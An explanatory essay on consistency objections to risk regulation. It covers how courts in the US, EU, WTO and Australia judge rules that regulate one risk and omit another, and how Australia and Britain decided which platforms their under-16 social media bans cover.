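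Johnson found that beliefs people already held, such as whether any exposure to a carcinogen eventually causes cancer, mattered far more than the comparisons. Most of his participants were volunteers from groups such as parent-teacher organisations, so the exact sizes of the effects may not apply elsewhere. The 22 people in his focus groups, by contrast, disliked comparisons of industrial risks with smoking or driving and wanted comparisons that would help with their own choices, such as tap water against bottled water. People may be more tolerant of a comparison on paper than of one made by an official in person. In a later note on the manual, Sandman conceded that research had not supported all its advice, but he stood by the warning against the worst comparisons, especially for angry audiences.

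### Whether whataboutism persuades people

Whataboutism is common in disputes between governments. In May 2021 Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. Russia answered Western protests by pointing out that in 2013 the Bolivian president's plane had to land in Vienna because of a false report that the leaker Edward Snowden was on it.

Later that year, researchers tested replies of this kind on 2,452 American adults, who read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, a foreign government mistreated refugees in overcrowded detention centres and planned to deport them. In both, the United States condemned the conduct and threatened to punish it. The researchers randomly varied whether the offender was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and whether it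 made no comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of double standards. Readers learned that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the facts behind the accusation of double standards.

| American misdeed in the accusation | Fall in approval of US behaviour, compared with no comment | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | 18 points | 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | 13 points | 9 points |
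| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | 7 points | No significant change |

People were sensitive to how similar and how recent the misdeed was, which are two of Aikin's conditions. They were much less sensitive to who made the accusation. Approval fell by 21 points when the accuser was Russia and 22 points when it was Germany. This is reasonable because fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation, so readers did not have to trust either government. The result may not hold for claims that nobody has checked.

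It is harder to say whether the readers were right to change their minds. Learning that the United States also meddles in elections is a good reason to think less of its behaviour but a weaker reason to oppose sanctions, since American hypocrisy does not make the mistreated refugees any better off. However, someone who doubts America's motives may also doubt that it would use sanctions to help refugees. The researchers estimated that nearly a third of the fall in approval came from readers becoming less convinced that the American criticism was sincere, although such estimates depend on strong assumptions.

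In January 2022 the researchers surveyed another 3,200 adults to test replies the American government might give to the accusation. Calling the accusation a distraction did not measurably help in either story. In the election story no other reply helped, including the claim that American interference had been meant to promote democracy. In the refugee story, pointing to America's wider record of taking in refugees reduced the damage to approval by eight points, and admitting the fault and saying the government had taken steps to correct it reduced the damage by 11.

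## How courts judge rules that cover one risk and omit another

A judge who hears a consistency objection has to decide whether the rule stands. If the scooter owner sued his town, the judge might use two terms from American law. A rule is *underinclusive* if it leaves out cases that its stated purpose would cover, as a scooter ban meant to protect pedestrians leaves out bicycles. It is *overinclusive* if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, such as scooters too slow to hurt anyone.

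His chances would depend on where he sued and what the rule restricted. American courts accept nearly any gap in an ordinary business or traffic rule, but they scrutinize gaps in a rule that restricts speech. In European Union and world trade law, consistency is part of the test. Australian judges have no separate consistency test, but they consider gaps when they ask whether a law serves its purpose.

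### American business and traffic rules

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids American states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. In *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), a parcel company used this guarantee to challenge a New York City traffic rule. The rule banned advertising on vehicles to avoid distracting drivers and pedestrians, but allowed firms to advertise their own business on their own delivery trucks. Railway Express ran about 1,900 trucks in the city and sold the space on their sides to other companies. The ban therefore applied to it, even though a poster is no more distracting on a parcel truck than on the advertiser's own.

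The Supreme Court upheld the rule. Justice William Douglas wrote that the city might have thought firms advertising their own goods caused less of a traffic problem. He added that equal protection did not require that "all evils of the same genus be eradicated or none at all".

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain why equality matters. He wrote that there is "no more effective practical guaranty against arbitrary and unreasonable government" than requiring officials to impose on everyone the principles they would impose on a minority. Officials who can choose to regulate only a few people avoid angering many voters. In the scooter town, a council that had to ban bicycles too would risk losing cyclists' votes at the next election, which would help protect scooter riders.

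Jackson also preferred striking down a rule as unequal to striking it down as unreasonable, the other main ground. A court that strikes down a rule as unreasonable leaves nobody able to regulate the conduct, but if it objects only to the inequality, the city can pass the rule again and apply it to everyone.

He still voted for the city because he saw a real difference between advertising one's own business and renting out space for profit. He thought the rental trade could grow into a serious nuisance. Future growth may be a good reason to treat the two differently, but his vote shows how easily even a judge who cares about equal treatment can find a difference.

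*Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) made such differences even easier to find. An Oklahoma law barred opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist, but let shops sell ready-made reading glasses to anyone. Douglas, writing again for the Court, said that reform may take "one step at a time", starting with the problem that seems most urgent to the legislature. He added that, as far as the record showed, ready-made glasses might be only a small business in Oklahoma.

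This approach is called rational basis review, and a court applies it in three steps:

1. It checks that the rule does not burden a fundamental right or sort people by something suspect, such as race.
2. It asks whether the rule could serve any legitimate purpose, including one the legislature never mentioned.
3. It asks whether a reasonable legislator could have thought that drawing the line there would help.

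Since *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the challenger has had to rule out every conceivable reason for the distinction a rule draws, so the scooter owner would almost certainly lose. After ten years without further regulation, residents may reasonably stop believing that the council is regulating "one step at a time", but a court applying *Lee Optical* does not require the council to say when it will take the next step.

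Judges defend this leniency by saying they are badly placed to rank risks. Nearly every statute leaves something out, so a court that struck down each incomplete one would leave few in force. But the leniency mostly removes Jackson's safeguard, since officials can again choose a few people to regulate without explaining why.

Comparisons occasionally succeed at this level. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for a hospital or nursing home on the same site. The city cited floods, crowding and harassment by pupils from a nearby school. The Court found that each concern either applied equally to the buildings the city allowed or amounted to giving way to other people's prejudice. It concluded that the permit requirement rested on irrational prejudice against the residents.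 The Court could eliminate the city's reasons one by one because the city had committed itself to a short list.

### Gaps in rules that restrict speech

Laws that restrict speech face a much harder test under the First Amendment. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply *strict scrutiny*, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that restricts speech without regard to content faces *intermediate scrutiny*. It must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary.

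In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18. The state relied on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson, who had found small links between playing such games and aggression. Anderson admitted that the effects were about the same as those of watching Bugs Bunny cartoons or seeing a picture of a gun, neither of which California restricted. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that this omission made the law "wildly underinclusive", which was enough to defeat it. The omission raised serious doubt about whether the state was pursuing its stated aim or simply disliked video games.

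Scalia found a second gap in the law. It let any parent, or even an aunt or uncle, buy the game for the child, which was an odd way to treat material that the state described as dangerous.

The first argument is strong because the comparison came from the state's own evidence. California could not say that cartoons were less harmful without rejecting the study it relied on. The argument about parents is weaker. Alcohol laws in many places let parents decide what a child drinks at home, and nobody infers that those legislatures think alcohol is harmless for children.

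Stephen Breyer, whose complaints about inconsistent regulation prompted much of the debate over cost tables, dissented. He would have deferred to the legislature's reading of the studies, and he made the same consistency objection to the majority's position. American law lets a state forbid selling a 13-year-old boy a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, and Breyer asked why it should protect selling the same boy a game in which he ties up and kills her. The majority answered that American law has long treated sexual material for minors as a special category and has never treated violence that way. This historical explanation is a weak answer to someone who asks whether the history makes sense.

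Four years later, the Court limited the argument that a law is invalid because of its gaps. Florida elects many of its judges. It forbids candidates to ask for campaign money personally, but their committees may ask, and the candidates may write thank-you notes. Lanell Williams-Yulee signed a letter asking for donations, and the Florida Bar disciplined her. She argued that a donor could feel just as much pressure when the committee asked.

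In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny but rejected, by five votes to four, the argument that a state rule violated free speech by restricting too little of it. Chief Justice John Roberts called this kind of argument counterintuitive. He wrote that the First Amendment contains no "freestanding" limit on underinclusiveness, and that a state need not deal with every aspect of a problem "in one fell swoop". A gap can still count against a law if it suggests that the stated interest is not the real one, or shows that the law doesn't advance that interest.

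In Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah (1993), the US Supreme Court treated the gaps in a city's rules as strong evidence that the city was targeting a religion. The church's members practise Santería, which involves animal sacrifice, and when they planned to open a church in Hialeah, Florida, the city passed ordinances against ritual killing. The city cited public health and cruelty to animals, but it still allowed hunting, pest control and kosher slaughter, and it let restaurants continue to throw out animal waste. The ordinances covered almost no killing except the church's.

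The second reason comes from *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979). To protect young defendants' privacy, West Virginia made it a crime for newspapers to print their names without a court's permission. The law did not cover radio, and by the time the newspapers printed one boy's name, at least three stations had broadcast it. The law failed because it could not keep the name secret, so there was no need to show that the legislature was hostile to newspapers.

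*Brown* and *Williams-Yulee* are easier to reconcile than they look. Florida had regulated the worst case and left out milder ones, since a committee's letter puts somewhat less pressure on a donor than a request from the future judge. California had left out cases that its own expert considered equally harmful. But Scalia, dissenting in *Williams-Yulee*, thought that Florida's exceptions also undermined the state's purpose, so the two precedents do not settle every case.

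### TikTok, pornography and children's accounts

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Court used *Williams-Yulee* to uphold the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The government feared that China would obtain the personal data of TikTok's 170 million American users. TikTok objected that the law exempted other kinds of app that could collect as much data. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and repeated that the government need not solve the whole problem at once. It found that TikTok's size and its exposure to a foreign adversary's control justified singling it out. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

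*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided that June, concerned a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults. It applies only to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The challengers objected that children could find the same material through search engines and on social media. The Court again applied intermediate scrutiny, and considered it reasonable for Texas to regard sites with a higher proportion of such material as less suitable for children. Three justices dissented, arguing that the Court should have applied strict scrutiny.

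These two rulings suggest that the test a court applies matters more than how much comparable risk a law leaves out. Under intermediate scrutiny, the objection that a law omits a similar risk has become weak on its own. That is why lawsuits over state laws on children's social media accounts depend so much on whether a law targets content.

Lower courts have disagreed. In September 2024 a federal judge blocked Utah's law, partly because it didn't restrict the features the state called addictive on websites other than social media. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit allowed Ohio's law, which forbids under-16s to open accounts on certain platforms without a parent's consent, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. One judge wrote the lead opinion, another agreed only with the outcome, and the third dissented. According to internetcases' summary of the decision, the law regulated content and so had to pass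 strict scrutiny, which it did.

Ohio's law leaves the final decision to parents, as California's did. Scalia counted this as the second gap in California's law in 2011, but the appeals court still upheld Ohio's. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called the ruling an unusual setback for NetChoice, the trade association that brought the case.

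Florida avoided much of the difficulty by defining its targets by their features. Its law bars children under 14 from social media sites with addictive features. According to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, ruled in October 2026 that the state may enforce the law because it does not regulate what the sites contain. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected". Truth Social is President Trump's platform, so if a Republican state's rule covers it on the same terms as Instagram, it is harder to believe that the state designed the rule to punish its critics.

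A day later the same court ruled on Georgia's law requiring parental consent for users under 16. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down an entire law. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports that the judges refused because the association had not shown the full range of services the law covers. It had named nine, including Reddit, Pinterest and YouTube, and had not listed all of its own affected members. The court needed to weigh the law's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones and could not do so from a few examples.

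The ruling leaves open whether Georgia's law is constitutional. In practice, it makes comparisons harder to make, since anyone who challenges a whole law of this kind has to describe everything it covers. This requirement seems sensible, because it is hard to judge where a law draws the line from a few well-known names on one side of it.

### "Consistent and systematic" in the European Union

In European Union law a government usually has to defend a gap itself. The treaties let companies sell services across borders, and a member state that restricts this must justify the restriction. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, asks in turn:

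1. Does the rule restrict trade between member states?
2. Does it serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or preventing gambling addiction, without discriminating by nationality?
3. Is it suitable, meaning that it pursues the aim in a "consistent and systematic" way?
4. Does it go further than necessary?

The phrase became prominent in the *Gambelli* judgment of 2003, about Italian rules on betting. The Court said that a state that encourages its citizens to gamble for the benefit of the treasury cannot justify keeping competitors out by citing the need to reduce gambling.

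*Carmen Media* (2010) is the leading case on comparing one risk with another. Carmen Media, a bookmaker in Gibraltar, wanted to take sports bets from Germans over the internet. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein refused, because German states reserved sports betting and lotteries for a public monopoly to limit addiction. But private firms could take bets on horses and run slot machines, and the authorities had relaxed the rules on machines in arcades, restaurants and cafés. The number of casinos had also risen from 66 to 81 between 2000 and 2006.

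The Court of Justice was concerned that the authorities were expanding, or tolerating the expansion of, games more addictive than those under the monopoly, in order to raise revenue. In that situation, a German court could legitimately conclude that the monopoly was no longer a suitable way to fight addiction. The Court of Justice did not object to different rules for different games as such, and it left the final decision on the facts to the German court.

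This comparison is stronger than the scooter owner's in one way, because the neglected risk was larger than the regulated one and the state was making it grow. Someone who gives up sports bets for a slot machine may end up worse off, so the gap gave reason to doubt that the monopoly reduced addiction at all. The Court also cared about the state's motive, since a wish for revenue explains the pattern far better than concern for health does.

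The same judgment accepted a ban on internet gambling even though betting shops stayed legal. Online gamblers are alone and anonymous and can play at any hour, with nobody to notice when they lose control. The Court considered these differences relevant, particularly for young people.

Whether a rule is consistent depends on its aim. Domnica Petersen, a German dentist, lost the right to treat patients under the public insurance scheme when she turned 68, while dentists outside the scheme could work at any age. In January 2010, the Court of Justice held that the age limit was inconsistent if Germany wanted to protect patients from ageing dentists, because the exception left private patients unprotected. But the limit could be justified if the aim was to share out jobs in the public scheme between older and younger dentists, provided that the scheme had too many dentists.

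This makes the test easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a government's lawyers can look for an aim that fits the omission. But the government still has to choose an aim, and the court can then check it against other rules. Jackson's version, which would make the majority share the burden, does not let lawyers pick an aim to fit the omission.

The demand for consistency also has limits in a federal country, where one state could otherwise undo the policies of all the others. In 2012 Schleswig-Holstein began to license online gambling, unlike the other 15 German states, then stopped about a year later. A gambling company argued that this made Germany's rules as a whole inconsistent. In *Digibet* (2014), the Court of Justice held that one state's temporary licensing did not necessarily make the others' bans unsuitable, since the German constitution gives the states their own powers.

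### Salmon, herring and aquarium fish

The most explicit consistency rule is in the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which are rules that protect people, animals and plants from diseases, pests and unsafe food. Each country may choose its own level of protection, even one that allows no risk. But under Article 5.5, it must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable differences between the levels it chooses in different situations if those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

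The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, divided this into three elements in a 1998 case about beef hormones. The complaining country has to prove all of them:

1. The other country has set different levels of protection in different but comparable situations.
2. The differences are arbitrary or unjustifiable.
3. They result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade.

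In the hormones case, the European Community had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones while letting farmers feed pigs two drugs, one of them a known carcinogen in animals. The Appellate Body agreed that this difference was arbitrary. Europe still won on this point because the third element, discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, was missing. The judges thought the ban came from real public anxiety about hormones and not from a wish to protect European farmers. An inconsistency that results from public fear can therefore be lawful under Article 5.5, which is meant to prevent protectionism rather than poor priorities.

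*Australia – Salmon*, decided later that year, reached the opposite result. Australia had banned imports of uncooked salmon since 1975 to keep out fish diseases, and Canada challenged the ban. Canada's best comparison was with frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, both of which Australia allowed in.

Situations are comparable under the first element if they involve a risk from the same or a similar disease, or the same or similar consequences. The panel that first heard the case found that bait and ornamental fish posed at least as high a risk as salmon for eating. This is plausible, since fishermen put bait straight into the water, while most salmon goes to a kitchen. Australia offered no good reason for treating bait and ornamental fish more leniently, which satisfied the second element.

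The third was harder to prove, because countries rarely admit that they are protecting their own salmon farmers. The panel looked for what it called "warning signals" and found that the difference in treatment was arbitrary and large, and that Australia had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. It also noted that a draft government report in 1995 had recommended allowing salmon imports under certain conditions, but the final version in 1996 kept the ban. Australia also had no comparably strict controls on moving salmon within the country. The Appellate Body accepted that these signs together showed a disguised restriction on trade, though no single one would have been enough.

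This resembles how the resident in the town updated her estimate of how likely a pretext was, one piece of evidence at a time. It also avoids a weakness in Scalia's reasoning in *Brown*, which relied mostly on one glaring gap in the law.

Article 5.5 does not specify which rule a country must change. In 1999 Australia replaced its salmon ban with import conditions and announced new import policies for bait fish and ornamental fish. This loosened the rules for salmon and tightened them for the other fish, which is often a sensible response when a government notices that it has been strict about the smaller risk.

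### Australia's freedom of political communication

Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech. As UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, explains, the High Court recognised a narrower protection in 1992. It reasoned that a constitution that sets up representative government implies a freedom to discuss political matters. A court that applies it takes these steps:

1. Does the law burden political communication?
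2. Is its purpose legitimate, meaning compatible with representative government?
3. Is the law suitable, so that it has a rational connection to that purpose?
4. Is it necessary, or is there an obvious and practical alternative that would restrict communication less?
5. Is it adequate in its balance, so that the benefit is worth the burden?

New South Wales said it wanted to prevent corruption when it banned political donations from anyone not on the electoral roll, including companies and trade unions. The High Court struck the ban down in *Unions NSW v New South Wales* (2013). A rich individual can buy favours as easily as a company can, and the judges could not see how banning donations from those sources but not from individuals served the stated purpose.

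Two years later, the property developer Jeff McCloy challenged a separate ban on donations from developers. Other businesses also want favours from governments, but developers depend heavily on officials' decisions about land, and official bodies had published eight critical reports on land development in the state since 1990. In *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015) the Court upheld the ban by six judges to one. The state had left out many donors in both cases, and it won the one in which it could point to a record that explained the choice.

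The first major test of this approach on social media is the challenge to Australia's rule against accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025. Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, each sued. The High Court of Australia frames the question in both cases as whether this part of the Online Safety Act is invalid, "wholly or in part", because it impermissibly burdens political communication. Seven judges heard the cases together on 3 and 4 November 2026.

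Outside the court, Noah Jones, a 16-year-old former plaintiff in the challenge to Australia's under-16 social media ban, said the government had "masked" censorship as child safety (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). He and another teenager had left the case over concerns that they might have to pay legal costs if it failed. In court, the parties did not seem to pursue his accusation. Carson and Stone (2026), in *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents*, expected the argument to be narrow because both sides appeared to accept that the law burdens political communication and has a legitimate aim. Reddit told the judges that it agreed with the goal of reducing harm, so it had to use its complaints about coverage to show that the law was badly designed rather than that its stated aim was a pretext.

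Reddit complained that the law covered both too little and too much. Its barrister, Perry Herzfeld, told the court that the law was "inept" because it left out other services where cyberbullying happens, such as gaming websites, according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). He also said that Reddit did not belong on the list, because it does not rely on networks of friends. These arguments bear on different steps of the test:

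| Reddit's argument | Where it bears | The difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| The law leaves out gaming sites where bullying also happens | Whether the law is suitable | A partial measure can still have a rational connection to its aim |
| The government should regulate harmful features instead | Whether the law is necessary | The alternative has to be obvious and practical, and about as effective |
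| Under-16s can no longer post or reply | Whether the burden is worth it | Children can still read much of the content without an account |
| Reddit lacks features central to social media | Whether the law covers too much | Being unlike Facebook in one respect does not make a service harmless |

The government defended the ban's coverage by pointing to the design of the platforms. Newsday's *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Joanna Davidson, listed seven risks that she linked to the platforms' features, including addictive use, poor sleep, depression and worse symptoms of ADHD. Bullying by other users was not on the list. That weakens the comparison with gaming sites, because a service can have plenty of bullying without the features that worried the government. It also raises the factual question of whether some of the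 omitted services have those features.

Both sides also relied on the fact that children can still see material without an account. Herzfeld said this showed how little the law protects them, while Stephen Lloyd, for the government, argued that it meant the burden on communication was small. In The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026), Lloyd describes the law as reducing children's ability to send and receive content "incrementally", without targeting any political viewpoint. The government's position is coherent if most of the harm comes from features that require logging in, such as feeds tailored to users' past behaviour, but Herzfeld's argument is stronger if the harm comes from the content itself.

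Enforcement may be the weakest part of the government's case. ABC News cites a study in which 85 percent of a group of Australians aged 12 to 17 were still using the restricted platforms. Lloyd said it was unclear whether the technology or the companies were at fault, but that the law would help anyway. The suitability test is easy to pass, so the law would probably pass it despite the poor results so far. Those results matter more at the last step, where the judges compare the law's actual benefit with what children lose.

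France's experience suggests that such a law may be more vulnerable in court for covering too much than for covering too little. Carson and Stone report that the French Constitutional Council struck down a similar law in August 2026 because it did not distinguish adequately between types of platform. Australia had already issued rules limiting its law to services with features such as endless feeds and personalised recommendations. Those limits would help the government answer the objection that succeeded in France, though Reddit would still say that it was wrongly included.

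The High Court of Australia had not ruled in *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia* by 3 December 2026, according to the court's case page. Newsday had expected a judgment to take months.

### Evidence of a bad reason, or a defect in itself

The cases point to two quite different faults that a gap can reveal, and a challenger needs to know which one to argue.

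As the pretext calculation showed, a gap is evidence of a bad reason when an honest government would probably have closed it. This inference was strongest in *Brown*, where the state's own expert rated the omitted risk as equal to the regulated one, and in *Hialeah*, where the exemptions left the rules applying to almost no one outside one church. There is much less reason for suspicion when a government never considered the omitted risk, or left it for later because it was smaller. A good explanation can also rebut the evidence, as the record of corruption did for New South Wales in *McCloy*.

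A gap that stops a rule from achieving its purpose is a defect, whatever the motive behind it. West Virginia's law could not keep names secret while radio stations could broadcast them. Most gaps do less damage, and how much depends on how many people switch to what the rule omits. Suppose the scooter ban ends 100,000 trips that used to injure ten pedestrians, and bicycles are equally dangerous. If riders replace 30,000 of those trips with bicycle trips, the ban still prevents seven injuries. If they replace all of them, it prevents none, though people still lose their scooters. *Carmen Media* describes a worse case, in which people may switch to a more harmful activity. For an under-16 rule, a court would want to know how many children switch to services that the rule omits and how harmful those services are.

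Unequal treatment can also be a defect when the government owes equality for its own sake, as it did when the police fined scooter riders from only one estate. WTO members have promised one another a limited kind of equal treatment, and a ban can breach that promise even if it keeps some disease out. Where no such duty applies, a rule that prevents harm is not defective merely because it is incomplete. *Lee Optical* is right on this point, even if it is too lenient when governments are asked for their reasons.

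The remedy also depends on the flaw the court finds. In 1991 Congress banned automated calls to mobile phones, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls argued that the exemption favoured one kind of speech over theirs. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed, but it removed the exemption and left the ban in place, so the consultants still could not make their calls. Reddit faces a similar risk with its comparison to gaming sites, because Parliament could respond by adding those sites to the list.

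## Which services an under-16 social media rule covers

Australia has already settled one such argument by extending its rule. The under-16 law, which Parliament passed in November 2024, requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. It lets the communications minister exempt services through separate rules. The draft rules the government circulated in February 2025 exempted broad kinds of service, such as messaging, games and education, and only one service by name, YouTube.

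### TikTok's case against the exemption

The government defended YouTube's exemption in one paragraph of its discussion paper. It accepted that children use YouTube for entertainment, but said that parents and schools also rely on it as an important source of education. It also said that young people mostly use other streaming services to watch short entertainment videos.

In a submission dated 4 March, TikTok (2025) called exempting YouTube "akin to banning the sale of soft drinks to minors but exempting Coca-Cola". It argued that YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts, copies TikTok and works in almost the same way. It also objected that an exemption by name would last no matter how much YouTube changed, and that the government had relied on research from 2021, before Shorts reached Australia. It said the exemption would give Google, which owns YouTube, a monopoly over users under 16, and that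 adults who disliked age checks would move to YouTube too.

TikTok's best argument was that the government's paragraph on education applied different tests to YouTube and its rivals. The government asked whether YouTube was an *important* source of education, but whether its rivals were *predominantly* used for entertainment. A service can meet both descriptions, and by the government's own account YouTube did. TikTok also pointed out that the law bars children from holding accounts but not from watching. A teacher could still show a class a YouTube video, so the educational benefit was a poor reason to let children have accounts.

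TikTok was less convincing when it cited an analysis that found about 12 times as much educational content on TikTok as on YouTube. The figure compares the proportion of educational videos each app showed, so it depends on whose feed the analyst looked at and what he counted as educational. A company that picks one favourable analysis is like the scooter manufacturer that publishes one survey out of ten.

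The soft drinks comparison isn't quite fair to YouTube either. Coca-Cola is only a soft drink, while YouTube offers full-length lessons and documentaries as well as Shorts. A closer comparison would be a shop that sells both cola and milk. That suggests restricting Shorts and leaving the rest of YouTube available, but the draft rules only allowed the government to include or exclude a whole service.

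Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, objected that teenagers on YouTube would encounter the same recommendation algorithms and harmful content. Snap, which owns Snapchat, asked the government not to favour any single company. These companies compete with YouTube for teenagers, so their agreement adds little support to the objection, but anyone could check that the features were alike.

TikTok accepted Parliament's decision and asked only to be treated the same as its competitors. The government could do that by exempting either more services or fewer.

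### What the regulator advised

The minister asked Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator Julie Inman Grant, for advice. Her *Advice to the Minister for Communications* (2025), dated 19 June, recommended dropping the exemption. She started from the purpose of the Act, which is to reduce the risk of some social media platforms harming under-16s. She took the harm to be mainly harmful content, such as material about self-harm, and excessive use that interferes with children's sleep or schoolwork. She treated bullying and grooming as secondary because other schemes already dealt with them.

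This provided a test for whether two services are alike, which the Coca-Cola comparison lacked. For the purposes of this rule, services are alike if they expose children to those harms, whatever else they offer. She used two kinds of evidence to show that YouTube exposed children to them.

The first was a survey of children aged 10 to 15, of whom 76 percent had used YouTube, more than any other platform. Of those who had ever seen potentially harmful content online, 37 percent said their most recent or most significant experience of it was on YouTube. Of those who had seen online hate, 21 percent named YouTube.

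These figures show that many children encounter harmful content on YouTube, but not that YouTube is riskier than its rivals. A site that most children use will account for many of their bad experiences even if it is fairly safe per hour of use. Comparing the services would take the number of bad experiences per hour on each. Still, justifying the exemption required some sign that YouTube was safer, and the survey provided none.

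The second kind of evidence was a comparison of features. YouTube had endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, visible measures of popularity and an algorithmic feed, all of which TikTok and Instagram also used widely. YouTube's short videos advanced to the next one automatically, while users had to swipe on TikTok and Instagram. The commissioner also cited research from the Black Dog Institute, a mental health organisation, which found that people who spent more hours a day on YouTube had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia. This evidence is weaker, because poor sleep may lead people to watch more videos.

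The commissioner was more cautious in her advice about whether covering YouTube would make children safer. Children without accounts could still watch videos, but they would lose protections that work only when they are logged in, such as limits set by their parents. She expected the effects to be "mixed". The case for ending the exemption required evidence both that it was inconsistent with the Act and that closing children's YouTube accounts would reduce harm. She had good evidence for the first claim but much less for the second.

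Apart from these doubts, she objected to naming any service because a company can change its product after a minister exempts it. She mentioned a *New York Times* report from that month that YouTube had loosened its moderation of videos.

### YouTube's reply and the government's reversal

YouTube replied that it is a video library that people increasingly watch on television, not a social network. It also cited government research in which most parents considered YouTube suitable for children under 15.

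The point about television has some merit, since parents can more easily notice a film on the living-room screen than a phone in a bedroom, and people watching on a television seldom post comments. More than half of YouTube viewing over home Wi-Fi in Britain now happens on a television, according to informitv's *UK to limit YouTube access for under 16s* (2026). But that figure covers viewers of all ages, so it is weak evidence of how a 14-year-old uses Shorts. And if the harms the Act is meant to reduce come from endless feeds, it matters little whether YouTube counts as a social network.

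On 30 July 2025 the government announced that the rule would cover YouTube after all, and ministers cited the 37 percent figure. YouTube Kids, a separate app for younger children, stayed exempt. When the rule took effect in December, it applied to ten platforms.

This was levelling up, and the minister had little choice under the Act. She could have removed the inconsistency by exempting TikTok and Instagram too, but then the law would have covered almost none of the services Parliament meant it to cover. Anyone who thought the whole law was a mistake would have had to persuade Parliament to repeal it.

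The reversal is also some evidence about the government's motives. TikTok had accused it of deciding first that YouTube must be exempt and then looking for reasons. A government that wanted above all to please Google would have been less likely to give way when its own regulator objected. The reversal fits a government that had thought of YouTube as a school resource and had not looked closely at Shorts, though a new minister had taken over by then, which may also explain the change.

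### Britain's feature test

Britain began by following Australia but later changed its method. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), first published in June, said the government planned to use "the same model". Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a law firm's summary, quotes a definition from that stage covering platforms "whose purpose is to enable social interaction".

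By November, the ban had grown to cover any popular service that recommends content or includes private messaging, according to Coldicutt's *Why can't the UK make good online safety policy?* (2026). That would include Spotify, which recommends songs, and nearly every way children write to their friends.

The regulations that ministers put before Parliament on 8 December are narrower. EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026) notes that both Houses still have to approve them. If they do, services will have to use effective age checks to keep under-16s from holding accounts from 26 May 2027. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), the ban applies to services where users can see content from other users and which meet either of two conditions:

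- The service has an infinite feed, which lets children scroll for hours.
- The service has persuasive features, such as likes, stories that disappear after a time or recommendation algorithms, and users can prominently interact with one another.

KBY Technologies' *UK Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), which summarises the government's explanatory memorandum, adds that children must be likely to use the service, and that services whose primary function is gaming, messaging, education or health can be exempt. The whole test then looks like this:

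covered = other users' content **and** likely use by children **and** (infinite feed **or** (persuasive feature **and** prominent interaction)) **and not** an exempt primary function

The government expects the test to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Press estimates of the total range from 150 sites in TechSpot's *The UK's social media ban could hit 150 sites* (2026) to as many as 200 in Irish Legal News' *UK government announces social media ban for under 16s*. Ofcom, the regulator, must publish a first list by 7 May 2027. Services with more than a million monthly British users must tell Ofcom by 29 April whether they think the rule covers them.

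The government says it defines the covered services by their features because it wants to target "harmful design and functionality" without banning technology for its own sake. According to KBY Technologies, the memorandum rules out exempting services on size alone, because children face risks on small services too. The YouTube exemption lacked that kind of consistency. In a separate impact assessment, the government puts the net cost to business at £0.7 billion a year. According to CMS's *The UK social media ban for children*, the Prime Minister conceded that the ban would not be "cost-free" for young people either, since social media has benefits.

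The treatment of other services depends on what people mainly use them for:

| Kind of service | Under-16 accounts | Other rules that Britain plans |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Allowed, if gaming is the primary function | Limits on contact with strangers, location sharing and livestreaming |
| Messaging, such as WhatsApp and Signal | Allowed | Limits on contact with strangers, where a service permits it |
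| Music, such as Spotify | Allowed | The same limits, if the service has those features |
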